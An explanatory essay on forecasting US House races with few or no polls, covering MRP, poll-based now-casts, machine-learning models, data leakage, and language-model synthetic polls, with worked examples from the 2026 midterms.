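The Democrat gets 156,960 of 316,000 votes, or 49.7%, and loses. If every adult voted, the Democrat would win with 50.8%. The model can therefore estimate every group's opinions correctly and still predict the wrong winner because of turnout. Turnout probably caused most of the polling error in 2026.

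Suppose a neighboring district has the same past vote but 120,000 graduates and 300,000 older non-graduates. Applying the same percentages there gives the Democrat 47.8%, with no interviews in the district.

Real models divide each district into hundreds or thousands of groups. Many define these groups partly by how people voted in the last election. The census doesn't ask about this, so modelers also have to estimate how many people are in each group.

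### Early tests on American opinion

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips tested how well MRP estimates state opinion in *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in the States?* (2009), using surveys about gay rights and polls from the 1988 presidential election. They set aside part of the data to measure each state's true opinion, then tried to recover it from smaller samples of the rest. MRP was more accurate than averaging each state's respondents, and its advantage was largest when the samples were small. They concluded that a single large national survey could be enough to estimate opinion in every state.

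Christopher Warshaw and Jonathan Rodden extended the test to smaller areas in *How Should We Measure District-Level Public Opinion on Individual Issues?* (2012). They found that MRP predicted the results of referendums in congressional districts better than either the raw survey averages or the districts' presidential vote.

In *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?* (2013), Matthew Buttice and Benjamin Highton tested the method on a wider range of opinions and found that its accuracy varied a great deal from one question to the next. It worked well when differences between states were large and the modeler had a good predictor of them. Otherwise, partial pooling made the states look too similar.

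House elections meet both conditions unusually well. Districts vary widely in how they vote, and the past presidential vote predicts most of that variation. But this means MRP has less to add. A model that includes past votes should be nearly as accurate as past votes alone, so the fair test is whether it beats a forecast based on the district's partisan lean plus the national swing. Results from single-issue referendums don't show that it does, because the presidential vote is a weaker guide to those.

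### Constituency forecasts in Britain

The longest public record of MRP in elections comes from the United Kingdom, which elects its House of Commons from 650 single-member constituencies. British pollsters rarely survey individual constituencies, so nearly all constituencies have few or no polls of their own.

The polling company YouGov published an MRP forecast for the 2017 UK election. It correctly predicted that the Conservatives would lose their majority, when most forecasters expected them to increase it. It also showed Labour ahead in Canterbury and Kensington, which the party had never won before, and Labour won both. Benjamin Lauderdale, Delia Bailey and colleagues describe the method in *Model-based pre-election polling for national and sub-national outcomes in the US and UK* (2020).

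YouGov counted its forecast as correct in 93% of constituencies. Only 70 seats changed hands in 2017, so anyone who predicted no change would have got 89% right. The forecast's main achievement was using about 50,000 interviews a week across the country to identify some of the seats that changed, including a few that nobody was watching.

Later elections were less flattering:

| Election | Forecaster | Conservative seats: forecast | Result | Labour seats: forecast | Result |
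|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | YouGov | 302 | 317 | 269 | 262 |
| 2019 | YouGov | 339 | 365 | 231 | 202 |
| 2024 | More in Common | 126 | 121 | 430 | 411 |
| 2024 | YouGov | 102 | 121 | 431 | 411 |
| 2024 | Survation | 64 | 121 | 484 | 411 |
| 2024 | Savanta and Electoral Calculus | 53 | 121 | 516 | 411 |

(The last row is from mid-June 2024, about two weeks before the vote. The results leave out the Speaker.)

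In 2019 YouGov interviewed about 100,000 people in the final week, twice as many as in 2017, but its error on Conservative seats grew from 15 to 26. The larger sample couldn't reduce an error that all the interviews shared. YouGov's forecast from two weeks before the vote, which gave the Conservatives 359 seats, was much closer to the result.

In 2024 every forecast in the table gave Labour too many seats. Ordinary national polls had also overestimated Labour's lead, at roughly 17 points when it won by 10. MRP forecasts start from survey answers too, so there was no reason to expect them to be free of this error.

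The forecasters also disagreed with each other far more than their sample sizes could explain, and the highest estimate of Conservative seats was more than twice the lowest. They treated undecided voters differently and differed on where the Conservatives would lose the most votes. The party's share in Great Britain fell from about 45% to 24%. If it had lost the same number of points everywhere, its share in a seat where it had 60% would have fallen to about 40%. If it had instead lost the same fraction of its vote everywhere, its share in that seat would have fallen to about 33%, and it would have lost many more safe seats.

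Partial pooling pushes an estimate toward the second pattern, because it reduces the differences between places. In 2024 YouGov added a correction for this, which it called "unwinding". How much to correct is a matter of judgment, and the choice has a large effect on the seats that a forecaster would otherwise call safe.

MRP's record in Britain is decent evidence that it can predict surprising results in individual seats without local polls. The evidence is weaker for the US House, where two parties get nearly all the votes and past results already predict most of the pattern of results across districts.

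### Focaldata's House forecast in 2026

Focaldata, a British firm with experience of MRP, tried a similar exercise in the 2026 midterms. Its *US midterm elections 2026*, published on election day, combined public polls and fundamentals with about 30,000 interviews from monthly surveys for the *Financial Times*. Its most likely outcome was 237 Democratic House seats, with a 90% range of 225 to 251, but Democrats won at least 260.

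The central estimate was typical for 2026, but the range was too narrow. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% range of 26 seats implies a standard deviation of about 8, and a result of 260 seats should then occur less than once in 300 elections. Call the Map had a similar central estimate, but its much wider range only just included the result.

Focaldata argued that surveys underrepresent Republicans with little trust in institutions, even after weighting for past vote. Among Trump's 2016 voters, 90% of those with no trust in the news media voted for him again in 2020, compared with 66% of those with at least moderate trust. A survey that misses the distrustful voters will understate Republican support. This explains the 2020 polling error well, but in 2026 the polls understated Democrats.

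The forecast mixed several kinds of evidence, so its error isn't a clean verdict on MRP. Some arithmetic suggests that the problem was mostly national. Democrats needed about 52% of the two-party vote to win 218 seats, and each further point brought them about eight more. The final generic-ballot polls had Democrats ahead by 9 points, or 54.5% to 45.5%. By this rule they should have won about 238 seats, almost exactly what Focaldata predicted. (The figure of eight seats comes from the 2026 result itself, so nobody could have used this exact rule beforehand.)

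All those interviews therefore seem to have produced about the same national total as a forecast based on past votes and the generic ballot. They may still have improved the forecasts for individual districts, but we can't tell that from the national total.

CBS News, which had used MRP to estimate House seats in earlier midterms, was further off. In late October it projected 229 Democratic seats, according to Open Magazine's *Democrats Projected To Win 229 House Seats* (2026).

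### The now-cast, step by step

MRP needs the individual answers to a large survey, which most forecasters don't have. FiftyPlusOne's now-cast needs only published polls.

The estimate starts with the district's partisan lean plus the Democrats' lead in the generic ballot, which was 5.2 points in late July 2026. A district that votes 6 points more Republican than the country would therefore start with a 0.8-point Republican lead.

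The modeler then compares the districts that do have polls with their starting points. For any polled race, subtracting the lean from the polling average gives the national lead the race implies. Texas votes about 12 points more Republican than the country, and early July polls had its Senate race within a point, which implied a national Democratic lead of around 12 or 13 points. A single race can mislead because the candidates might be unusually good or bad, so the modeler averages over many. According to FiftyPlusOne, the average Democratic lead implied by 25 races in early July was 7.4 points, with an average of 8.1 for the 16 Senate races and 6.2 for the nine House races.

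A regression does this more formally. It predicts district polls from the starting points, whether an incumbent is running, and how that incumbent did in past elections. The modeler can then use the same coefficients to estimate opinion in districts without polls.

Suppose the regression shifts every district 1.5 points toward Democrats and adds 2 points for Republican incumbents. If the example district has a Republican incumbent, the Republican lead grows from 0.8 to 1.3 points.

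When real polls arrive, the now-cast keeps its estimate close to them. With one poll, the estimate can differ from the poll by about 2 points, so if a poll in this district shows the Democrat ahead by 5, the estimate moves to a Democratic lead of at least about 3. The error sizes in the previous section would give a lead of 2.4, so the now-cast gives a single poll slightly more weight than those errors imply. This does little harm to the full forecast, which puts less weight on polling in a race with few polls.

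#### From today's polls to Election Day

To turn the now-cast into a forecast, FiftyPlusOne first adjusts for the usual movement against the president's party. In midterms from 1998 to 2022, that party typically lost another 1.7 points between 30 July and the election, so the model moves every district by that much. The adjustment was in the right direction but far too small in 2026, when the polls moved by almost 4 points and the result was another 5 points beyond the polls.

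The model then adds uncertainty. In late July it allowed about 4 points for national movement and 5 points for events in a single race. House seats without polls got another 9 points, with a small chance of much larger misses. If these are independent standard deviations, the total is

√(4² + 5² + 9²) = 11 points

National and local events have less time to change opinion as the election approaches, but the 9-point error remains if nobody polls the seat. With an error that large, a candidate with an estimated lead of 2 points has a 59% chance of winning, and one with a lead of 9 has an 84% chance. The now-cast can therefore separate districts that clearly lean to one side from those that don't, but it is little help in predicting who will win a district that looks even.

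### Combining polls, fundamentals and ratings

FiftyPlusOne combines the now-cast with other evidence. It makes three forecasts for each district, one from polls (real or estimated), one from fundamentals, and one from expert ratings, and gives more weight to the kinds of evidence that have been more accurate in past elections. The basic idea is to make each weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical size of that forecast's past errors.

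If the errors were 9 points for the now-cast, 8 for fundamentals and 10 for ratings, the weights would be about 33%, 41% and 26%. If several real polls cut the now-cast's error to 4 points, its weight would rise to 71%.

FiftyPlusOne makes some exceptions to the rule. It limits how far a "safe" rating can shift the forecast for a competitive House race, because in past elections such ratings made the forecast worse in upsets that the polls had detected. It also adjusts early ratings, which tend to lag behind the national mood.

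Published weights from an earlier model give a better idea of what estimated polls are worth. In 2024 538, as FiveThirtyEight was then called, also used a regression to estimate polls in districts without any. Morris built that model as well. Its weights in competitive districts were:

| | Expert ratings | Fundamentals and generic ballot | District polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No polls | 42% | 56% | 2% (estimated from other districts) |
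| A dozen polls | 9% | 20% | 71% |

The estimated polls got just 2% of the weight because they added almost no new information. They were built mainly from partisan lean, incumbency and the generic ballot, which the fundamentals already included, whereas a real poll contains answers from people in the district.

The weights don't carry over directly to FiftyPlusOne's 2026 model, because its fundamentals forecast uses no polls and the generic ballot is part of the now-cast instead. The now-cast should probably get more than 2% of the weight in that model. But in a seat with no polls, much of what the now-cast adds must still come from national polls.

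The 42% for expert ratings makes sense because, when a race has no polls, handicappers who talk to the campaigns are often the only source with recent information about the candidates. 538 found that a party's candidates won "Likely" seats by 11 points on average, but with a standard deviation of 10 points, so even these ratings left a lot of doubt about the margin.

The three forecasts also aren't independent in an unpolled seat. The now-cast and the fundamentals both depend on partisan lean, and handicappers look at it too. If a district's politics have changed since the last presidential election, all three can be wrong in the same direction, and their agreement will look more reassuring than it should.

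FiftyPlusOne partly corrects for this by measuring how wrong its combined forecasts would have been in the past. This gives it about 100,000 errors, one for each seat in each week of a campaign, but they come from only about ten elections, so the model adds extra uncertainty. It also widens the uncertainty for a seat when polls are scarce or the three forecasts diverge.

FiftyPlusOne leaves AI-generated polls and other people's MRP estimates out of its polling averages. An MRP estimate for one district uses answers from people in every other district, so the estimates share errors. Treating 435 of them as separate polls would count one survey 435 times. This is a good reason to keep them out of a polling average, but they can still be good forecasts, and FiftyPlusOne calls the technique valid for prediction.

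### Pollsters choose the close races

The now-cast has to estimate opinion in unpolled districts using data from polled ones, and pollsters don't choose districts at random. In July 2026, ten House districts had enough polls for an average. FiftyPlusOne listed six of them, and the leading candidate was ahead by less than 3 points in all six.

An extreme example shows how this could mislead a model. Suppose Republicans would be expected to lead by 10 points in each of 100 similar districts, but local factors, such as a strong challenger or a scandal, typically move the true margin by 6 points. Pollsters hear from the campaigns which races are close and survey only those within 5 points.

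About 20 districts then get polls. Republicans lead by an average of 2 points in those districts and 12 in the other 80. A modeler who saw only the polls would conclude that Democrats were doing 8 points better than expected in this type of district. Applying that to the other 80 would give a Republican lead of about 2 points in each, which is 10 points too low on average.

Pollsters' information is never that good, and the now-cast is partly protected because it starts from partisan lean and the generic ballot. The polled districts mainly affect the national adjustment and the adjustment for each party's incumbents. The incumbent adjustment can still be biased by which districts get polled. If pollsters survey Republican incumbents mostly when they are in trouble, the model will underestimate the ones nobody polled.

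Campaign polls make the problem worse, since campaigns publish polls partly to attract money to races that look winnable. Correcting each poll for its sponsor's average bias doesn't solve this, because the bias comes from which districts have polls and would remain even if every poll were accurate.

It is hard to tell how large the effect was in 2026. In late July, district polls implied a national Democratic lead of 6.7 points, while the generic ballot showed 5.2. The gap could mean that pollsters were choosing districts where Democrats were unusually strong, or that the generic ballot was understating Democrats, as it did in November. Earlier in July the two measures were almost the same, so some of the gap may be noise.

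Democrats won more than a dozen House seats where none of ten forecasters had favored them. If selection had been the main problem, forecasters would have overestimated Democrats in Republican districts without polls. Either the selection effect was small, or the much larger national error hid it. In a year when the national polls are accurate, the selection effect might be easier to see, and forecasters could predict Democratic gains that don't happen.

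This is less of a problem for MRP because a national survey can reach people in every district, including those that campaigns ignore. That is probably MRP's biggest advantage over the now-cast for finding neglected races. Its estimates still depend on who answers the survey.

### Unusual candidates and places

Both methods work by assuming that a district resembles others like it, so they are weakest where it doesn't.

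The formula for partial pooling shows how much MRP can learn about a single district. In 2024 the presidential and House margins differed by an average of 4.2 points in contested seats, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6 points of vote share. With 69 interviews in the district, the weight on local answers is

w = 69 / (69 + 2,500 / 2.6²) = 0.16

If a Democrat's true support is 5 points of vote share above the pattern, the estimate will show less than 1 of those points on average. The Democrat in Texas's 23rd district beat the margin implied by past votes and the national swing by about 7 points. Even if all 7 were due to the Republican candidate's reputation, a national survey of 30,000 people would have shown only about 1 of those points.

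This caution is justified because, with so few interviews, most of the apparent local differences are noise, and a model that fit them all would make larger errors on average. But the same caution causes the forecaster to miss the rare district where something unusual is happening.

Enlarging the survey increases the weight on local answers only slowly. With 100,000 interviews, or 230 per district, the weight would rise to 0.38. A separate poll of 600 people in one district would get a weight of 0.62, so a forecaster with a limited budget might use MRP to list possibly competitive districts and then poll those directly.

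The now-cast has no local interviews in an unpolled seat. It includes an incumbent's past results, so it can account for a member who usually runs ahead of the party, but not for a new challenger who is running an unusually good campaign or an incumbent whose reputation has just collapsed. The fundamentals forecast adds candidates' experience and fundraising, and the ratings add the handicappers' opinions, but none of these measures what voters think.

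### The national polling error

Neither method can correct an error that affects the whole country. A now-cast that starts from the 2026 generic-ballot polls repeats their 5-point error in every unpolled district, unless polls from other districts reduce it. Morris calculates that district polls also understated Democrats, by 3.3 points, so they could have corrected only part of the error.

MRP has the same weakness because census weights can't correct for respondents who are unlike the rest of their demographic group or for a wrong turnout model.

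A forecaster can at least allow for this error when stating the uncertainty. 538's model in 2024 allowed about 3 points of national error on the margin, plus 2 points for problems with the generic ballot. Together these come to √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 points, so a miss of 5 points would be unusual but not shocking. The same model allowed about 6 points for factors specific to one district, so even a perfect national poll would have left most of the uncertainty about any single race.

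The two kinds of error need different remedies. Better estimates of local opinion would help a forecaster decide which of two similar districts is more likely to change hands, but better national polling and turnout models would have helped more in predicting that Democrats would win 260 seats rather than 237.

### Comparing polled and unpolled seats

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of forecasting errors in polled and unpolled House seats for either 2024 or 2026. That would be the most direct test of whether models can substitute for missing polls. Morris's ranking after the midterms compares forecasters with each other, not polled seats with unpolled ones.

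Data exist for at least one model. FiftyPlusOne records the number of polls in each seat alongside its past errors and has published its raw back-tests.

Comparing the average errors in polled and unpolled seats would be misleading, because pollsters choose competitive seats and 538 found that exact margins are harder to predict in lopsided districts. Unpolled seats could therefore show larger errors even if polls did not improve the predictions. A fairer test would compare polled and unpolled seats that had similar expected margins before the vote.

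Another approach is to hide the polls in districts that have them, forecast those districts as if they were unpolled, and see how much worse the forecast gets. The three versions of *ElectIt* make a similar test possible for 2026. Ebanks and colleagues warn that their version without polls misses scandals and surprisingly strong challengers, so comparing it with the version that uses all polls should show how often the polls reflected them. They plan to publish an evaluation once every race is decided.

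Hiding polls from the model tests it only in districts that pollsters chose, so it can't fully show how well the model works elsewhere. In districts with no polls, or with a single partisan poll, as in North Carolina's 9th, the model has to be tested against the election results. A forecaster could make that test much more informative by publishing a predicted margin and error range for every unpolled seat before the next election.

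## Machine learning and language models as election forecasters

In most of the models described so far, the forecaster decides in advance that partisan lean, incumbency and the national vote each shift the margin, and uses past elections to estimate by how much. Machine-learning methods can also find patterns that nobody specified, for example that fundraising matters more in open seats. This could help in races with few polls, where the forecaster has to rely mostly on this kind of data. But these methods need many examples to tell a real pattern from a coincidence, and there have not been many elections.

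### Ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty for large weights. It picks the weights β that minimize

Σ(actual margin − predicted margin)² + λ Σβ²

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Ordinary regression might put a large weight on fundraising because of a few odd races. The penalty shrinks that weight toward zero unless many races support it.

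A decision tree sorts races with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether Trump carried the district by more than 5 points. Its prediction for a new race is the average result of the past races with the same answers. A single tree's predictions can change a lot with small changes in the data, so a random forest averages hundreds of trees, each grown from a different random sample. Boosting grows small trees one after another, each fit to the errors left by the earlier ones. Boosted trees can be very accurate, but they start to fit noise if the modeler doesn't limit them.

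Trees can't extrapolate. If the largest generic-ballot lead in the training data is 8 points, a tree treats a lead of 14 exactly like a lead of 8. Ridge regression predicts a bigger Democratic vote for a lead of 14 than it would for a lead of 8, which is right only if the relationship is still linear at that range.

### Decision Desk HQ's 2026 model

Decision Desk HQ trains all three methods on contested general elections from 2016 to 2024 and averages the margins they predict. For a House seat, the main predictors are the district's last presidential margin, the generic ballot, and whether the election is a midterm and under which party's president. The model also uses a measure of money:

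money = candidate's receipts + outside spending in support − outside spending against

If a race has no finance data, the company fills in the average, and so treats a challenger about whom nothing is known the same as one with ordinary fundraising. The published method lists incumbency as a predictor only for the Senate. Omitting it probably makes House forecasts only slightly less accurate, since the incumbency advantage there is now 1 or 2 points.

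The company then blends the result with polls, giving them more weight as they accumulate, and converts the combined margin into a probability. Market prices come last. If V is the amount traded on a race, the weight on the market is

w = w_max × V / V₀ if V is above a minimum, and 0 otherwise

with the weight capped once V reaches V₀.

Here is the whole calculation for two races with the same fundamentals. The settings are invented because the company doesn't publish its own. Polls get a maximum weight of 0.8 at 10 polls, the typical error is 8 points, and markets get a maximum weight of 0.3 at $1 million of trading, with a minimum of $100,000.

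| Step | Race with no polls | Race with 12 polls |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | R +3 | R +3 |
| Random forest | R +1 | R +1 |
| Boosted trees | R +2 | R +2 |
| Average of the three | R +2 | R +2 |
| Polling average | none | D +4 |
| Weight on polls | 0 | 0.8 |
| Combined margin | R +2 | D +2.8 |
| Democrat's chance before markets | 40% | 64% |
| Market price for the Democrat | 55 cents | 70 cents |
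| Amount traded | $40,000 | $600,000 |
| Weight on the market | 0 | 0.18 |
| Democrat's final chance | 40% | 65% |

In the race with no polls, prediction market traders disagree with the model about who is ahead, but too few of them are trading for the market price to be reliable evidence. The forecast depends entirely on the fundamentals.

The published formula appears to use the same typical error for both races. With the error sizes used earlier, ten polls should cut the error from 8 points to about 3.2, which would give a candidate leading by 2.8 points about an 81% chance of winning instead of 64%. Using a single error size makes a model too cautious in well-polled races, too confident in unpolled ones, or both.

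Decision Desk HQ makes a useful allowance for races with few polls by giving older polls more weight. It does this because, according to its *Polling Methodology*, it found no sign that early polls of House races are less accurate than late ones. The company needs at least two polls to publish an average.

The model gave Democrats a 62% chance of winning the House and forecast 227 seats when Decision Desk HQ launched it in July 2026. Its final probability of 84% was the lowest in Morris's ranking. One election can't show whether the model was too cautious, but nothing in its record suggests that three learners do better than one simple regression.

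### What market prices add

The company's director of data science, Scott Tranter, said at the launch that prices can reflect breaking news weeks before polls do. That is most plausible in races with many traders. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi's prices for the 2024 state presidential and Senate contests were more accurate than every poll-based model in the study. House districts were an exception, because Kalshi ran those markets for only six days and few people traded, which made the prices less accurate.

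This supports requiring a minimum trading volume, but it also means prices help least where polls are missing. In 2026 Kalshi listed markets for all 435 districts, according to *Reconciling District Prediction Markets and Seat-Count Buckets in U.S. Midterm Elections* (2026). Every neglected seat therefore had a price, though probably with little money traded on it. Morris reports that the markets' small lead over FiftyPlusOne in House races disappeared in the fall.

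Traders don't seem to have foreseen the size of the Democratic win either. Kalshi also let people bet on how many seats Democrats would win, in bands of four from 210 to 249 and a single band for 250 or more, and Democrats won at least 260.

### The small-sample problem

Decision Desk HQ warns that each election adds fewer than 500 races to its data. Five elections provide roughly 2,000 races, which is a small dataset for machine learning but seems like enough to estimate a few weights.

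For some purposes it is far fewer. Suppose that the national swing and the local surprises each have a standard deviation of 5 points of vote share. Over 2,000 races the local surprises average out, but there are still only five national swings. The variance of the average error is

25/5 + 25/2,000 ≈ 5.0

Ten independent races, each with a variance of 50, would give the same variance. So the 2,000 races provide about as much evidence as ten independent races on whether a model leans toward one party.

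The problem is even worse for midterms. Decision Desk HQ's model has a variable that combines the president's party with the type of election. From 2016 to 2024 there was one midterm under a Republican president, in 2018, and one under a Democrat, in 2022. Everything the model learned about midterms under Republican presidents therefore came from 2018, and a tree that splits on this variable fits that one year rather than a general pattern.

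Comparisons between districts in the same election are much safer, because the national swing affects both districts and cancels out. Two thousand races are plenty to estimate how strongly partisan lean predicts the margin. They may also be enough to tell whether money matters more in open seats, though only a small share of races are both open and competitive.

A forecaster can get more data by including older elections. Ebanks and colleagues use every election since 1946 for *ElectIt*, which gives them 40 national swings, 20 of them in midterms. But many of those elections took place when split-ticket voting was common. Their model handles this by letting the weights vary around a common average. A random forest has no such structure unless the modeler builds it in, so it has to learn from the data that voters in 1978 behaved differently.

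### How the test year leaks into training

Researchers test a model by training it on part of the data and having it predict the rest. Leakage occurs when the training data contain information that a forecaster would not have had before the vote, which makes the model look better than it is.

The most common cause of data leakage in election research is a random split. Suppose a researcher trains a model on a random 70% of all races since 1974 and tests it on the remaining 30%. About 300 of the races from 2010 will be in the training set, so the model can learn how far the country moved toward Republicans that year before predicting the other 130. If the national swing and the individual race each add an independent error of 5 points of vote share, a model forecasting a new year has an error of √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points. A random split reveals the national swing, so the measured error falls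 to about 5.0.

Amlani, a political scientist, trained a random forest on congressional elections from 1974 to 2018. It picked the winner in 2,803 of 2,981 test races, or 94%, with a typical error of 5.2 points of vote share. The test races were a random 30% from across the whole period, and the predictors included a term for each election year, so the model could learn every year's swing directly. Amlani acknowledges this and names predicting an entire election cycle as the next step. The forest relied mostly on the standard fundamentals. The party's previous vote in the district was the most important predictor, followed by incumbency and contributions.

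A predictor can also contain the answer, as the winner's incumbency did in the 2025 spending model. *SR4-Fit* (Murali Krishnan and Hougen, 2026) uses census data to predict House results with short, readable rules. It avoids a random split by training on 2006 to 2013 and testing on 2014 to 2016, but the test period includes only two elections. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, its random forest averaged 0.94 and the readable rules averaged 0.91. But those averages include versions of the model that also receive the parties' vote percentages. In some tests of vote share, the model is given the Republican percentage and predicts the Democratic one. If both come from the same election, this is little more than subtracting from 100. If the percentages come from an earlier election, the test is fair, but the model is then using past votes, so the averages don't measure how well census data alone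 predicts results.

Splitting the data by year, as Decision Desk HQ does, prevents the worst of this, but a modeler can still tune the settings to the test years, as with any back-test.

### Page views, tweets and headlines

Better data might help more than better algorithms. In an unpolled race, forecasters lack recent information about the particular candidates, and people's online activity provides some evidence of their interest in those candidates.

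#### Wikipedia

Salem and Stephany (2020), in *Wikipedia: A Challenger's Best Friend?*, collected page views for 1,755 congressional candidates in 2016 and 2018. Their model predicted the winner 97% of the time when some candidates in a race had no page. Such races are easy to predict because candidates too obscure for a page almost always lose. When both candidates had a page, accuracy fell to 70%.

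The right baseline is a model that already includes incumbency and fundraising. It was 94% accurate, and adding page views didn't improve it. But the researchers' estimates of a challenger's chance of winning show why accuracy might miss a real gain:

| Type of race | Fewer page views than the opponent | More page views |
|---|---|---|
| Against an incumbent, raised less money | 2% | 8% |
| Against an incumbent, raised more money | 18% | 42% |
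| Open seat, raised less money | 16% | 39% |
| Open seat, raised more money | 64% | 85% |

In every row, both numbers are on the same side of 50%, so page views never change the predicted winner, but they can make the probability more accurate. If half of the challengers in the second row had more page views than the incumbent, knowing which half would improve the expected Brier score by about 0.014. Page views are free, and this improvement is roughly a seventh of what a first poll provides in an even race.

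This result is promising for under-polled races because challengers who outraise an incumbent are often in competitive ones. But it needs to be tested on new elections, since the numbers come from only two years, and in 2018 many strong Democratic challengers would have won without anyone looking them up.

#### Tweets

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Hybrid Method of Sentiment Analysis and Machine Learning Algorithm*, classified 1.7 million tweets about presidential candidates as positive, neutral or negative. They combined these classifications with polls, census data and economic data for 153 state results, covering the 50 states and the District of Columbia in 2012, 2016 and 2020. The classifier matched human labels on 68% of a sample of 150 tweets.

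Boosted trees were 95.4% accurate with or without the tweets. Adding tweets improved the accuracy of six other methods by 1 to 3 percentage points, but those tests mixed the three years together, so information about each year's swing could leak from the training data into the test data. Polls were by far the most important predictors.

The researchers also trained on 2012 and 2016 and predicted 2020, which is a fairer test. Under the usual rule of calling each state for the party with more than a 50% chance, the boosted trees missed about six of Biden's states, for an accuracy of about 88%. Assuming every state would vote as it did in 2016 would have been 90% accurate. The researchers then required a 90% probability before calling a state Republican, and accuracy rose to 96%. They chose that cut-off after seeing that the model was too favorable to Republicans in 2020, which a forecaster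 could not have known before the election. The same rule would have lowered accuracy in 2024, when the country moved toward Trump.

Even then, the two remaining misses were Arizona and Georgia, the closest states of 2020, and the tweets made no difference to either. A neural network went from seven misses to two with the tweets, but one election with 51 results is weak evidence that the tweets caused the improvement. House districts would be even harder to forecast, because few tweets mention a House candidate and fewer come with a location inside the district.

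#### News headlines

The student paper *Using Machine Learning Techniques to Predict United States House of Representatives Elections* (Mishra and Lee, 2023) reports the most impressive result, a typical error of under 2 points of vote share for its best model. Mishra and Lee fed headlines about each candidate through a neural network that reads text in order, then used ridge regression to combine the output with partisan lean, the economy and past results.

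The model's accuracy is a reason to look for leakage. In 2020 the presidential and House margins in the same district differed by an average of 4.6 points, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2.9 points of vote share. Predicting each district's House vote from its presidential vote that day would therefore have been less accurate than this model, and headlines are unlikely to contain more information than the presidential vote.

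An error near 2 points could have several ordinary causes. Headlines from after the election would reveal the winner, randomly splitting races between training and test sets would reveal the swing, and a small test set could produce a low error by luck. These problems may not have occurred here, but ruling them out would require using only headlines from before a fixed date, training only on earlier elections, and comparing the model with one that has the same inputs except the headlines. If the error stayed near 2 points, the model would be the most accurate House forecast anyone has made.

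### Simulated voters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on vast amounts of text, including much about politics. A researcher can describe a person to a model, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio, and ask how that person would vote. Repeating this for thousands of invented people produces a synthetic poll, also called a "silicon sample."

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of real survey respondents from 2012 to 2020, and its answers matched their actual votes 90% of the time. This accuracy is less surprising given that the descriptions included party and ideology, and roughly nine in ten partisans voted for their own party's presidential candidate in those elections.

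A language model trained on text about the 2016 election can repeat the result from memory instead of predicting it. This is also leakage, and it is harder to prevent because nobody outside the company that built the model can check the training data. Researchers usually deal with this by testing a model on an election held after its training data end. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), for example, considers only the 2024 election because GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff is June 2024.

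#### Tests on the 2026 midterms

The best test so far is Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026). The researchers drew 1,000 invented voters for each of 14 states from a detailed population table matched to the 2024 results and Pew's party identification figures. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for the probability that each person would vote for each candidate. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with that day's polling averages.

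| | Synthetic polls | Real polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and the study's first author is Morris, whose site refuses to use synthetic polls. But the researchers finalized the forecasts in advance, and neither method performed well.

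The gap between synthetic and real polls narrows if we remove each method's average error, which is mostly a national miss. The remaining error is √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the synthetic polls and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 for the real ones. The synthetic polls were therefore nearly as good at showing which states were better for Democrats than others. Much of that must come from the 2024 results that Verasight built into the sample. To be useful in an unpolled district, a synthetic poll has to be more accurate than a forecast that uses those past results directly, and the comparison with real polls doesn't test that.

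Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, ran a similar experiment on the House. They gave their simulated voters life stories, memories of political events and, in some cases, recent news. The model then worked through the steps that psychologists think people follow when they answer a survey question. They used MRP to turn the answers into national and district estimates. The simulated voters favored Democrats by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

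The researchers treat most of this gap as left-leaning bias. But Democrats led by about 14 points in the early December count, so the simulated voters were 4 or 5 points too Democratic. The real polls were off by about the same amount in the other direction.

The two experiments erred in opposite directions in the same election. Jonaitis and colleagues found that adding life stories and news moved the estimate toward Democrats. They also found that voters who had seen news were more Democratic than those who hadn't, although this difference was very uncertain. If choices like these can shift a national estimate by several points, a forecaster can't correct the next synthetic poll by assuming it has the same bias as the last one.

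#### Groups that are too alike or too different

A synthetic poll of a district depends on the model accurately predicting how different kinds of people vote. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports for Pew that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and sometimes give nearly unanimous answers. Verasight, however, found in 2026 that its simulated groups differed in the right direction but by too little, with the largest errors among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

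How the researchers questioned the models may explain part of the contradiction. If 60% of some group backs the Democrat and the model gives each invented member the most likely answer, the result is close to 100%. If the model gives probabilities instead, its estimate may be too close to 50%. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that a third method, asking GPT-4o mini directly for the percentage of a group that would choose each answer, was more accurate than role-play on 84 policy questions. Opinions on policy change more slowly than opinions of candidates, so the finding may not carry over to House races.

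Earlier tests showed errors too large for forecasting any close race. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes a study by Morris and Verasight in which models missed Trump's approval rating and the generic ballot by 4 to 23 points. The average error for major demographic groups was about 8 points.

### Asking a model for the forecast

Asking a model to predict the outcome directly is simpler than having it simulate voters. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) used predictions that nine versions of various models made almost daily in 2024 about how voters would rate the candidates in exit polls. All nine overstated Harris's favorability. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two versions went over 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller. Internet access did not consistently improve the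 predictions.

Those models are now old, and the prompts were simple. Newer models can search for polls and read them properly, but their forecasts then depend on what they find. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, the commentator Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots in October to consult polls, betting markets and Wheeler's own model. All ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. Without the polls, six expected Republicans to keep the Senate. This was an informal test with one answer per chatbot, but it suggests that the correct forecasts came mainly from the polls.

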